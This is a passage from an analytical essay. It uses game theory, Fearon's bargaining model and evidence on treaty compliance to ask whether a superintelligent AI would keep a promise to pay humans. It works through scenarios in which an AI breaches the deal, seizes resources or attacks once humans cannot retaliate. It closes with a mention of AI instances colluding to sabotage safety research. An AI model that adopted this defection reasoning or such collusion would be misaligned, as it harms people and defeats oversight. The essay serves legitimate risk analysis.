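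## Repeated play and reputation

The members of the Arab League had to go on dealing with one another after 1956 and after 1967, whatever each thought of the others' conduct. The expectation of future dealings is one of the main reasons a party might keep a promise it would gain by breaking today. A government that sends no troops to help an ally avoids risking them, but it may lose the ally's help in its own next war and some of the ally's trade. It does better to keep the promise if these later losses would be larger than the immediate gain. Game theorists have worked out when this happens in a simple model, which also makes it easier to see what changes when one party is a superintelligent AI.

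### When a costly promise is worth keeping

The model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each choose whether to keep their side of a deal or break it. Four payoffs describe it from one party's point of view:

- T, the temptation, is what the party gets if it breaks the deal while the other keeps it.
- R, the reward, is what it gets if both keep the deal.
- P, the punishment, is what it gets if both break it.
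- S, the sucker's payoff, is what it gets if it keeps the deal while the other breaks it.

The payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S. Each party does better by breaking the deal whatever the other does, so if they meet only once, both break it and get P, although both would have preferred the R they could have got by keeping it.

Now suppose they play round after round with no fixed end, and a single breach ends cooperation for good. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. A party that always keeps the deal gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A party that breaks it gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping is at least as good when

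R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A party with a discount factor of 0.95 easily exceeds it.

The relationship might also end for reasons unrelated to any breach. If it survives each round with probability 0.4, a payoff in the next round is worth only 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38 of the same payoff today. That is below the threshold of 0.5, so breach is worth more in total than keeping the deal, about 5.6 against 4.8. Even a party that did not discount the future at all would do better by breaching, because its effective factor would be only 0.4.

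Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each party expects the other to break the deal in every round, neither gains by keeping it, however patient they are. Real parties also forgive more than the parties in the model, as the League's members did, and their milder punishments deter less.

### States that expect to meet again

States come fairly close to meeting the model's assumptions. They seldom disappear, so a government that breaks a treaty can expect its successors to face the same neighbour for decades. The two states also deal with each other over trade, borders and debts, so a breach in one area may reduce cooperation in the others. Other governments that see the breach may also become warier of signing anything with the offender.

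These further losses lower a party's expected payoff after a breach. If they come to 1 point a round in the example above, the payoff after a breach falls from 1 to 0, and the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If they come to 2 points, the threshold falls to about 0.33, and even the party with an effective factor of 0.38 should keep its word.

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, gave an example of such restraint to the podcaster Daniel Filan (2025) in episode 44 of AXRP. The United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources without serious military opposition, but it buys Guatemalan coffee instead. Salib's explanation is that seizure would still take some effort, while trade takes little and both countries expect it to continue. That is plausible, but the United States also has other partners to consider, so the example doesn't show how much of its restraint comes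 from the value of trade with Guatemala and how much from the value of its reputation elsewhere.

Filan guessed that everyday arrangements between people that rest on reputation rather than contracts hold about 80 per cent of the time. Salib replied that reputation works better among parties who know each other and deal with each other repeatedly than among strangers. States are closer to the first group, since there are only about two hundred of them. But the people who decide for a state may care less about its future than the state's long life would suggest. Salib mentioned leaders whose private interests differ from their country's, and a leader who will leave office in two years may not mind the harm a breach does in ten.

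The alliance record fits this account in one respect, since major powers, which Leeds thought had less to lose from a breach, were less reliable. But nobody has shown how much of states' compliance comes from expecting future dealings and how much from habit, domestic law or a sense of obligation.

### The last round

Cooperation is much harder to sustain when both parties know which round is the last. Suppose it is the tenth. In that round, neither party has future dealings to lose, so both break the deal. Since they will break it in the tenth round regardless, neither gains anything by keeping it in the ninth, and both break it then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

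People rarely know that they will never meet again, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, argues that a known last round is sometimes realistic. Its article *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that the game is plainly over once one party can betray the other with no realistic chance of retaliation. European powers signed treaties with Native American peoples and drove some of them off the land when they could no longer resist. The East India Company helped Mir Jafar, the commander of Bengal's forces, become the province's ruler, and soon afterwards the Company ruled Bengal itself.

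MIRI chose these cases to make a point, and it also notes that some European factions mostly kept their deals. The cases show that such betrayals happen, but not how often. The part of the argument about payoffs is stronger, and the condition above can make it more exact.

Suppose that under the government's deal, the AI produces 1 unit of output a year with people's help. If it pays the tenth it owes, it keeps 0.9. If it stops paying, it keeps all of its output for a year, but people then withdraw their help for good and its output falls to a lower level, θ. Here T is 1, R is 0.9 and P is θ, so the AI needs a discount factor of at least 0.1/(1 − θ) for continuing to pay to be in its interest.

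| AI's output without people, as a share of its output with them | Discount factor it needs to keep paying |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.50 |
| 85% | 0.67 |
| 89% | 0.91 |
| 90% or more | No factor below 1 is high enough |

The last round therefore depends on the value of people's help, not on a date. If people can do nothing else to hurt the AI, it arrives when their help adds no more to the AI's output than the payments take away. After that, the AI would rather end cooperation than continue it, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma for the AI.

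Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, finds the same dividing line in a bargaining model. If the AI does not care about people, exchange can leave both sides better off only while the AI's independence (the θ of the table) is below 1 minus the share that people must receive, or 0.9 for a share of a tenth. This condition does not include the AI's capability, so a very capable AI that still depended on human labour and human-built infrastructure could have good reason to pay for them. Mohseni assumes, rather than derives, that independence grows with capability, and names two developments that would end the dependence: AI that can do all human work, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. If new tasks for people kept appearing, the dependence might never end.

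In the ten-round game, players expect a breach in the last round, which gives them a reason to breach in the round before it, and so on back to the first. This need not happen in the government's case, because in the early years it would harm the AI more to lose its electricity than to lose future trade.

Salib accepted that if both sides can foresee a date in the near future when trade will stop being worthwhile, each has a reason to strike now. As far as Filan could remember, the mathematician John von Neumann used this reasoning to argue for an immediate attack on the Soviet Union. The two superpowers never fought an all-out war, but neither could be sure that one was coming. An AI that improves every year gives people better grounds for expecting that trade will stop being worthwhile.

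### A patient AI

A government may plan only as far as the next election, while an AI that expects to run for millions of years might value the distant future almost as much as the present. Patience helps up to a point. In the table, an AI with a discount factor of 0.95 would keep paying at 89 per cent independence, while one with a factor of 0.6 would already have stopped at 85 per cent.

Beyond 90 per cent, a more patient AI has a stronger reason not to pay, because it gains from every year in which it does not pay and gives more weight to those future savings. Patience also cannot make up for a relationship that is unlikely to last, as the example with a survival probability of 0.4 showed. For an AI, that probability could represent the chance that it still needs people in the next round.

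*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, by the economist Henry Thompson (2025), makes a more hopeful case for patience. It considers a superintelligent AI that has no rivals and gives no weight to human welfare, in a world where people can neither punish it nor escape. If the AI is patient enough, it takes only part of what people produce, because taking everything would leave it less to take later. Rulers who expect to stay in power have the same reason to tax their subjects instead of plundering them.

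This is restraint, which isn't the same as keeping a promise. An AI could break its agreement to hand over a tenth, start taxing people, and still leave them enough to keep working. Thompson also describes a bargain in which people threaten to produce only what they need to survive, so a patient AI has to pay in advance for anything more. In that bargain the AI performs first, whereas in a human–AI agreement people do. Both arguments also apply only if people can produce something the AI wants.

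### Other AIs as onlookers

An AI that needed nothing from people might still need other AIs. *Against Coercion* (2026) predicts that there will be several superintelligent systems, running on different architectures in different jurisdictions, and argues that they would value a shared contract with people partly as protection against each other. An AI that cheated people might then lose the trust of other AIs it needed, which would lower its payoff after a breach.

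Whether reputation would deter an AI from breaking its agreements with people depends on what other AIs would learn from the breach. European governments kept making treaties with one another while they broke their treaties with Native Americans. Writers at MIRI note that any damage those governments expected to their reputations did not stop them. Other AIs might conclude only that the offender breaks promises to parties that can't retaliate. That would not worry an AI that can retaliate, but it should worry one that expects to fall behind, since it could be the next weak partner. Reputation would therefore protect people best if the AIs were about equally powerful and unsure which of them would lead.

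Other superintelligent AIs might have better evidence than reputation. Researchers at MIRI wrote programs that could read each other's source code before playing a prisoner's dilemma. One of them, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. The researchers proved that any two FairBots cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. Superintelligent AIs that could inspect one another similarly would have little need to study how each had treated people. States can't inspect each other this way, which is partly why their reputations matter.

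Thompson gives rivalry a different role. If people can move from one AI's territory to another's, an AI that takes too much from them loses their future output to a competitor. This works only if people are free to leave and worth attracting, but it doesn't require any AI to care about another's honesty.

### Many small trades

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) make the most detailed case for lasting cooperation. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who wrong them. They argue that trade with people would then be worth more to an AI than a single seizure of everything people own.

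Their game begins without trade. Humans and an AI each choose either to ignore the other or to attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently. If both ignore, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack.

A contract not to attack would not solve the problem, because a successful attack would leave no working court to enforce it and perhaps nobody to bring the case. A human–AI agreement has the same weakness. It is closer to the grand contract that Salib and Goldstein reject than to the small contracts they recommend.

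In a small contract, an AI might supply a vaccine in return for time on people's computers. Without courts, this is another prisoner's dilemma: each side gets 3 if both perform and 1 if both cheat, and if only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. With courts, the injured party can sue, which cuts the cheater's payoff from 5 to 2, so both sides prefer to perform. They can then trade again, whereas an attack ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could get from any attack.

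Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more trades. That is true only if a party discounts very little between one trade and the next. An endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), where δ is now the discount factor per trade, and this exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.95 per trade, the whole series is worth 60. More frequent trade can raise the total above 5,000. If the discount factor is 0.95 per year, 86 trades a year are enough. If the relationship also has only a 0.4 chance of surviving each year, about 1,600 trades a year are needed. Since Salib and Goldstein imagine billions of contracts, impatience alone does not defeat their argument, provided that each trade keeps its value.

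A more serious problem is their assumption that an attack leaves both sides with the totals given above, whatever they had already earned from trade. An AI that attacked after 1,700 trades would end up with 5,000, less than the 5,100 it already had. A real AI would probably keep its earnings and add whatever it seized. Past trades would then not affect its choice, and it would compare the 5,000 with what it expected to earn from future trades. Even without discounting, it would attack once it expected fewer than 1,667 more trades. Salib and Goldstein do say that cooperation requires a game with no predetermined end, so their result does not cover MIRI's last round.

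Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a party that expects to be attacked does better by attacking too. If trade is worth 5,500 to the AI, the AI should attack if it thinks the chance of a human attack is above one in three. If trade is worth 10,000, that chance would have to exceed five in six. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar result in a game where people choose between trusting an AI and pre-empting it. In that game, peace is an equilibrium only if the AI values confrontation less than peace.

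All of this concerns AIs that Salib and Goldstein call moderately powerful, roughly human level with wide margins on both sides. They set aside AIs that could reliably overpower humanity, which might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. If the first AIs considered for rights were already that strong, they write, granting or withholding rights would make no difference. But they think an AI could become very powerful before reaching that point, because of comparative advantage.

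Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still hires Betty, a slower accountant, for $300, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost billing. An AI limited by a shortage of chips might likewise pay people to look after its servers, even if it could do that job better itself, and use the chips for whatever it valued most. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the argument would fail if energy were the scarce input, because people need energy to live and the AI would do better to take it.

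Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, expects the unfavourable case. Comparative advantage shows that two parties who both go on existing can gain from trade, but not that the weaker one's work is worth more than the land and sunlight it uses. Horses could still do useful work after the car arrived, but it was not always worth their feed. The two sides agree about the economics but disagree about what a superintelligent AI would be short of, and nothing in the treaty record helps resolve that disagreement.

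Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs any right to improve or copy themselves, because a moderately powerful AI could use such rights to become powerful enough that it no longer needs people. The government in the opening example grants the AI both rights, so their argument is better read as a warning against that deal than as a reason to expect the AI to keep it.

### How far the estimate should move

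Most of the promises in the alliance data came from states that expected to go on dealing with each other. Once people's help is worth less to an AI than what it pays them, it loses that reason to comply, and the estimate should fall below the rate for states. How far it falls depends on the share of kept promises that states kept only for the sake of later dealings, which nobody knows. If states kept 60 per cent of their costly promises, and a third of those only for that reason, the estimate would fall to 40 per cent. It would fall almost to zero if nearly all of the kept promises were kept only for that reason.

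While the AI still needs people, the adjustment could go the other way. A patient AI that traded with people every day and had rivals ready to replace it might have stronger reasons to keep its word than a government near the end of its term. But the promise also has to hold once the AI no longer needs people. Repeated play can support the promise at that point only if people still contribute more than they receive and the AI expects this to continue indefinitely, or if other AIs would punish a breach.

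## Enforcement and the size of the capability gap

Besides losing future trade, a party that breaks an agreement may be punished. No court has police to enforce treaties, so a wronged state has to retaliate, stop cooperating with the offender, or persuade other states to pressure it. Each of these becomes harder as the offender grows stronger relative to everyone else, so evidence from treaty compliance between states may not apply to a superintelligent AI.

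### Enforcement without police

Critics of international law have long argued that it isn't real law, because nobody can force a state to obey it. *Outcasting* (Hathaway and Shapiro, 2011) replies that law has often worked without police. Medieval Iceland and the canon law of the Church shut offenders out of the benefits of membership, and many modern treaties do the same. The Montreal Protocol, for example, limits the production of substances that damage the ozone layer. If one member exceeds its limit, the others would only make things worse by producing more themselves, so the treaty enforces its limits by restricting trade. Members may trade certain substances only with each other, and a member that breaks the rules can lose that right.

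Some of the compliance that scholars observe among states is therefore compliance under threat of exclusion, which may mean little to a superintelligent AI.

Exclusion can hurt only a party that has benefits to lose. Hathaway and Shapiro cite Burma, which in 2011 was already so isolated that other states had little left to withdraw. A superintelligent AI that needed nothing from people would be just as hard to punish this way, though because of its strength rather than its isolation.

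Exclusion also favours stronger states. In 2003 the small Caribbean state of Antigua and Barbuda complained to the World Trade Organization that American laws kept its internet gambling firms out of the United States. According to the American trade office's own record (USTR, *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*), a panel found in 2007 that the United States had failed to comply with an earlier ruling, and an arbitrator decided that Antigua could retaliate by suspending intellectual property obligations worth up to $21 million a year. Antigua had not retaliated when Hathaway and Shapiro wrote, and they suggest that it had more to lose than to gain, since 58 per cent of its imports came from the United States. Its ambassador was still asking for a settlement eleven years after the ruling (Miles 2018, *Antigua 'losing all hope' of U.S. payout in gambling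 dispute*).

Even so, the United States argued the case through a panel, an appeal and two arbitrations, presumably because it wanted larger trading partners to respect the same system. A superintelligent AI might have no such partners.

A treaty on pollution from ships illustrates another limit. It requires a port to forbid a substandard ship to sail until the owner has repaired it, but if the crew sails anyway, only force can stop them. Hathaway and Shapiro conclude that exclusion needs no force when the benefit depends on what the excluders do, as in a boycott, but is weaker when the benefit depends on their permission. People who maintain an AI's servers could stop work. Once the AI maintains its own servers, people could forbid it to use the land under them, but, as with the ship, only force could stop it.

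### How the gap changes the value of a breach

In repeated play, a party has reason to keep a deal if δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), where δ is its discount factor, T is its payoff in the round when it breaches, R is its payoff in each round when both sides comply, and P is its payoff in each round after a breach. A loss of enforcement can be represented as a rise in P. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the party needs a discount factor of at least 0.5. If the other side becomes too weak to retaliate effectively and P rises to 2.5, the threshold rises to 0.8. At P = 3 the threshold reaches 1, so a party that discounts the future at all does better by breaking the deal, and above 3 even a perfectly patient party does better by breaking it.

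A patient party may show no sign of this change until the other side has lost most of its power to punish, and then break the deal after a small further loss. With a discount factor of 0.95, it keeps the deal until P reaches about 2.89, and with 0.99, until about 2.98.

A capability gap can raise P even if people are still useful to the AI. If the AI can take what it wants from them by force, it can break the agreement and keep much of the benefit of their work.

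### Fearon's bargaining model

Political scientists usually study power and agreement with a model that James Fearon made standard. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why states ever fight, given that war destroys things both sides could have shared. Two sides, A and B, divide something worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, but A loses c_A and B loses c_B from the fighting. War is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. Both sides prefer peace if A's share is between p − c_A and p + c_B, and such a share exists as long as war destroys anything.

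Suppose A has a 0.7 chance of victory and war would cost each side 0.1. A accepts any share of at least 0.6, and B concedes up to 0.8. If A's chance rises to 0.999 and the cost falls to 0.001, A accepts nothing below 0.998, which leaves B with at most 0.002. If the two sides had agreed to an equal split when they were equally strong, A would now gain 0.498 by breaching it.

The table adds the government's deal, in which the AI keeps 0.9 and gives people 0.1. The costs are illustrative. A negative gain means the stronger side does better by keeping its promise.

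| Chance of victory | Cost of war to each side | Least the stronger side accepts | Most the weaker side concedes | Gain from breaking an equal split | Gain from refusing to pay a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 1 | 0.498 | 0.098 |

The AI would have reason to keep a modest promise at a larger capability gap than it would an equal split. At a 0.999 chance of victory, it would still prefer to pay the tenth if a fight would cost it more than 0.099, so people would need to be able to damage roughly a tenth of what was at stake. If they asked for only 0.001, keeping the promise would be in the AI's interest even in the bottom row, and a thousandth of a very large total might be enough for people to live well. But as the AI grew, the cost of a fight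 could fall, and the share it would still have reason to pay would shrink.

Fearon's model measures a side's cost of fighting relative to what it would gain by winning, so a side with little interest in the prize has a high cost even if it expects little damage. An AI with almost no use for its last tenth might therefore keep giving it up to avoid a minor nuisance. If the AI's aims instead call for as many resources as possible, as much of the pessimistic literature assumes, its relative cost would be low.

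The stronger side can escape its promise without fighting by demanding new terms, which the weaker side may accept because it would do worse in a war. A researcher who counts breaches could then record an amended treaty and no violation. Compliance rates may therefore understate how often a change in power undoes a treaty's original terms.

### The problem before power shifts

A government that foresees all this has to decide what to do while it is still strong. Fearon extends the model to many periods and lets one side's chance of victory rise after the first. The rising side wants to promise generous future terms so that its rival won't attack it while it is still weak. But once it is strong, it will gain by demanding more, and no third party can hold it to its promise. This is a commitment problem, because both sides would prefer some lasting bargain to a fight, but the rising side can't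 credibly promise to keep it.

Neither side has to misjudge or hate the other for this to happen. In Fearon's model each knows the other's aims exactly. Nor does the declining side attack because it expects to be attacked later. It fears the peace it will have to accept. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders worried about Russia's growing army and what it would let Russia do in the Balkans. Russian leaders might have wanted to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. (He doesn't argue that this problem caused the First World War by itself.)

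Promises of this kind are probably rare in the treaty record, because governments that see the problem don't sign them. This selection effect removes the cases that most resemble a human–AI agreement.

How large a shift makes a fight worthwhile? Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple condition. Let the rising side's chance of victory increase by Δ in one step, and let war destroy a fraction d of everything at stake. If the declining side is patient enough, it prefers to fight at once whenever

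Δ(1 − d) > d.

When a state's chance of victory rises from 0.5 to 0.55, a war that would destroy 5 per cent of the total value at stake is enough of a deterrent to keep the peace. If the chance rises from 0.5 to 0.999, war would have to destroy about a third. A government might be able to fight early just by switching the AI off, which could destroy far less than that. It would then have good reason to refuse the deal, even though both sides would have gained from one that lasted.

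The condition depends on the speed of the change as well as its size. Powell discusses another model of Fearon's, in which territory gives its owner military strength, so each concession makes the next demand harder to resist. If power changes smoothly with territory, the two sides never fight. The rising side makes a series of demands, each of which leaves its rival just willing to give way. Slow growth in AI capability might prevent a war in the same way, but it wouldn't preserve the tenth, because people could lose it in small steps.

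The government's deal would also cause some of the shift in power that the government has to fear. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because it did not trust him to stop there. Fearon uses this as an example of a concession that would have strengthened the side that received it. The factories, copying and self-directed research that the government would allow would strengthen the AI in the same way on a much larger scale, and any later bargain would start from that stronger position. Mohseni adds that people may not know how capable the AI has become, so they could miss their last chance to refuse.

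A rising state can sometimes solve the problem by giving up part of its new strength. In the classical European balance of power, states that gained territory were expected to let others make matching gains, which Fearon interprets as a way to avoid preventive war. An AI could similarly accept a cap on its growth or leave people with some reliable means of hurting it. Either concession might make the agreement credible, but only by preventing the capability gap under which a human–AI agreement has to hold.

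### War with AIs of roughly human power

Simon Goldstein, who also proposed the AI rights described earlier, applies Fearon's model to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). He argues that people and AIs would be unusually likely to fight, for three reasons.

People and an AI might disagree about who would win a war. Scores on AI tests don't translate into a chance of victory, there has been no earlier war between people and AIs to learn from, and many people may refuse to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent. Suppose fighting would leave each side worse off by 0.1 of the value of what is in dispute. If the AI puts its chance of victory at 0.8, it will demand at least 0.7 of that value. If people put the AI's chance at 0.4, they will concede no more than 0.5, so no bargain satisfies both.

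Goldstein also expects large and sudden shifts in power. AIs improve as developers use more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear abruptly, and AIs may speed up the development of their successors. He sees little room for compromise over an AI's right to improve itself, because even a limited right would shift some power to the AI. An off-switch raises the same difficulty, since accepting one would weaken the AI.

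His remaining reason concerns the limits that enemies observe during a war. Human armies can spare each other's cities, or stop at a river or a coastline, because each side recognizes the line and has something similar to protect. AIs might have no civilians or territory, and their data centres might stand inside human cities. This difference also matters for enforcement, because a state can answer a tariff with a tariff, but people may have nothing comparable to withhold from an AI that has withheld something from them.

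Some of Goldstein's remedies are meant to create such correspondences. He suggests giving AIs a physical state, perhaps in Antarctica, and mentions a public list matching each human city with a computing cluster. He also recommends better measurement of AI abilities, limits on how fast they grow, and a place for AIs in democratic institutions. These measures might well reduce the risk of war between parties that can hurt each other.

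That qualification matters because he restricts the paper to AIs with roughly human-level power. Strategic models, he writes, have no application to "humans who step on ant-hills", since the stronger side loses less and less from conflict as the disparity approaches its limit. He also lists a single superintelligent agent among the parties his analysis could cover, which is hard to reconcile with the restriction unless that agent's total power is still comparable to humanity's. His analysis therefore bears on whether a human–AI agreement would survive its early years, but not on the later period, when the government most needs the promise to be kept.

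### A difference of degree or a threshold

If the capability gap is only a matter of degree, a forecaster could measure how compliance falls as treaty partners become less equal, then extend the trend to a superintelligent AI. Fearon's formula offers some support for this, because the minimum the stronger side will accept rises smoothly as its chance of victory rises and its costs fall, with no jump between a 0.7 and a 0.999 chance of victory. Antigua's trouble with the United States looks like a mild form of the trouble people would have with the AI.

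A smooth change in incentives can produce an abrupt change in conduct. In the table above, the AI's gain from refusing to pay rises from −0.05 to 0.098, and its best choice switches from paying to refusing where the gain passes zero. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, conflict is likewise the only equilibrium once the AI's net gain from confrontation reaches zero.

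A steady trend among states could hide many such thresholds. Suppose parties have discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all face the payoffs T = 5 and R = 3. When the payoff after breach is 0, 60 per cent of them keep the deal. At 1, 50 per cent do. At 3, none do, because enforcement and future trade no longer give any of them a reason to comply. A linear extrapolation from the first two figures would have predicted 30 per cent.

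Real parties have other motives, and those might not weaken as the gap grows. If a fifth of parties keep their promises regardless of the consequences of a breach, compliance never falls below a fifth, and a linear trend extended far enough would underestimate it. Whether the extrapolation is too low or too high depends on why parties comply, which a trend in compliance rates doesn't show.

The part of compliance that depends on enforcement seems better described by a threshold than by a trend. The states in the treaty data all had something to fear, if only from one another, so a trend among them describes how parties behave as that fear declines. A superintelligent AI without rivals might have nothing to fear. Its threshold would depend on how much damage people could still do and how much the AI wanted what it had promised them, and the treaty data include neither.

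### Restraint when nobody can punish the AI

Thompson argues that disaster would not necessarily follow if people lost all power to punish a superintelligent AI. The paper first considers an AI that wants zinc owned by people. The AI buys the zinc as long as people can punish theft and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it. The paper then supposes that people cannot punish theft and examines three other restraints on the AI.

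| What restrains the AI | Condition | How people fare if it holds | How people fare if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition between AIs | People can move to a rival's territory, and the AI is patient enough | They lose part of their output in every period | They lose everything once, then move and lose less to the rival |
| A stake in human output | People cannot leave, heavy theft would reduce what they produce later, and the AI is patient enough | They lose part of their output in every period | The AI takes everything, and keeps taking what remains |
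| Trade on credit | People produce only enough to live on unless the AI pays first, and the AI is willing to wait for delivery | They receive full payment, their best outcome | The AI ignores them, and they live at subsistence level |

The competition and stake cases share one test of patience, which has the same form as the condition for keeping a deal. Let G be what the AI gets by seizing everything now, M what it gets in each period by taking a moderate amount, and L what it gets in each period after a seizure. It takes the moderate amount if

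δ ≥ (G − M)/(G − L).

With G = 10, M = 6 and L = 4, the AI needs a discount factor of about 0.67. Thompson expects a digital mind with no natural lifespan to exceed that easily. But the model assumes L is below M, so that a seizure does lasting harm to the AI's income. If the AI could replace most of what people produced, L might be 5.5, and the threshold would rise to 0.89. At L = 6, no discount factor below 1 would be high enough.

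Even an AI that needs people may leave them little. Mohseni finds that people fall below their baseline when an AI with no concern for them has strong bargaining power, even if it depends on them completely. Thompson similarly acknowledges that slavery fits the stake model. A patient owner would feed and educate slaves so that they produced more, and would avoid torture that reduced their output.

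Trade on credit can work even when the AI has only one chance to take from people, because it cannot steal output they have not yet produced. If leaving people alone is worth 2 to the AI and buying their output is worth 2.5, it pays in advance as long as it values a payoff at delivery at least 0.8 times as much as the same payoff now. In the model's credit case, people receive the same top payoff as under effective sanctions, and they avoid theft even if trade fails. These payoffs don't fit Thompson's description, in which people do worse in each successive case.

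This favourable result comes from the assumption that robbing people who live at subsistence level is worth less to the AI than ignoring them. That may be true if the AI wants only their future work, but it would be false if it wanted the land under their farms or the ore they would have made into the zinc, since both already exist and people cannot withhold them by working less. Thompson appeals to comparative advantage, which faces Yudkowsky's objection about land and sunlight. Thompson adds that if an AI had no interest in people's resources, they could offer it something else it wanted in exchange for limiting the harm it did them, though they would need to have such a thing.

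If Thompson's conditions hold, a forecaster should raise the probability that people survive by more than the probability that they receive the promised tenth. Under competition, or when the AI has a stake in human output, the AI never trades, because it gains more by taking a moderate amount without paying. People get paid only when they trade on credit, with the AI performing first.

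## Internal structure: who is bound when a state or an AI promises

The bargaining models treat each party as one agent with one set of aims, which is a large simplification for states. The people who sign a treaty leave office within a few years, and the officials who later have to send troops may have opposed it all along, so the promise lasts only if the state passes it on from one set of officials to the next. An AI has a similar problem, because it may run as thousands of copies and may have rewritten itself many times before the government most needs the promise to hold.

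### How a promise outlasts the government that made it

Several parts of a state can hold its leader to a treaty. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must consent before the president can ratify one, so a ratified treaty usually has supporters in both parties. Courts may then apply it as law, and agencies plan their budgets around it. Voters can also punish a leader who goes back on a public commitment, which political scientists call an audience cost. Foreign governments may find a promise more believable when they can see that breaking it would hurt the leader at home.

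Earlier research suggests that democratic leaders face a backlash if they renege on an alliance, but they may be able to soften it. Xu, Quek and Souva (2023), in *Reneging on alliances*, point out that scholars know less about how far leaders can do this, and use experimental evidence to study the question. Leaders who can persuade voters to accept a broken commitment have little reason to fear a backlash.

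Foreign governments can add to the pressure by punishing the leader instead of the country. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* models this as a prisoner's dilemma in which other states refuse to cooperate with a leader they have seen cheat, but only while that leader stays in office. Citizens then have a reason to remove the leader if they would gain more from renewed cooperation than they would lose by removing the leader. Suppose they would gain 5 from renewed cooperation. If they would lose 2 by voting the leader out, they do it, and a leader who foresees this may not cheat. If removal would take a revolution in which they would lose 8, they leave the leader in office.

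Replacing leaders easily also has a drawback, since the new leader may depend on groups that never liked the treaty. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, under a president who had campaigned against it. The agreement had never gone to the Senate for consent. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, describe the worry that frequent turnover makes democracies more accountable but may make their long-term commitments less credible. They collected data on leaders whose support came from different domestic interests than their predecessors' support, to see how such changes affect decisions to maintain alliances.

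Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, extend the question to foreign policy in general. They argue that a leader with new backers may want new policies, but that democratic rules for choosing leaders and making policy weaken the incentive and the opportunity to change course. According to Rice University's news release *New Rice book*, the study covers leadership transitions from 1918 to 2018 and finds that democracies had more consistent foreign policies than other states.

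### Whether democracies are better allies

A state's general consistency doesn't show whether it will fight for an ally. Scholars had noticed that democracies' alliances last longer and inferred that democracies are more reliable allies. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, argue that this doesn't necessarily follow, because states use alliances to make their commitments credible. A state whose word others already trusted would have less need for a formal alliance, much as a borrower with a good credit record needs less collateral. Long formal alliances could therefore be a sign that a state's word is weak without them, and a democracy's word might be weak partly because its leaders change. An alliance can also last for decades simply because no war tests it.

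Nieman and Gibler argue that democracies look reliable mainly because most of them are in peaceful regions, where their promises are rarely tested. They accept that the usual explanations (respect for law, stable foreign policy and concern for reputation) are reasonable, but think these miss the effect of geography. Peace may even come before democracy, because a state that no neighbour threatens can spend less on its army and has less reason to concentrate power. Peaceful surroundings would then produce both the democratic institutions and the record of kept promises, and the institutions might have contributed little to that record.

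In an earlier paper, *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously*, Gibler and Nieman test this with a split-population model, which allows for some cases never having been at risk of the event being studied, just as some patients may be immune to a disease. Once they also model how states develop, they find democracies no more reliable in alliances than other states. They also find that alliances formed during conflict are particularly unreliable.

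It is therefore uncertain whether democratic institutions make states more likely to keep their alliance promises. If they add little, a forecaster shouldn't much lower the estimated chance that an AI would keep an agreement just because it has no senate or voters. The structures an AI does have could matter more.

### One system or many copies

A government that wants to break a treaty usually needs many people to cooperate. Suppose it needs ten officials, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of refusing or telling the press. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. If ten copies of one AI held those posts and always decided alike, the chance would be 20 per cent.

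Copies of an AI with different instructions and memories may not make the same decisions. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from powerful AI, suggests that developers could use this. After withdrawing a scheming AI from use, they could offer to pay it to review its past actions and identify where its instances secretly colluded to sabotage safety research. The proposal assumes that one instance might inform on the others if paid, but also that the others may have colluded successfully until then.

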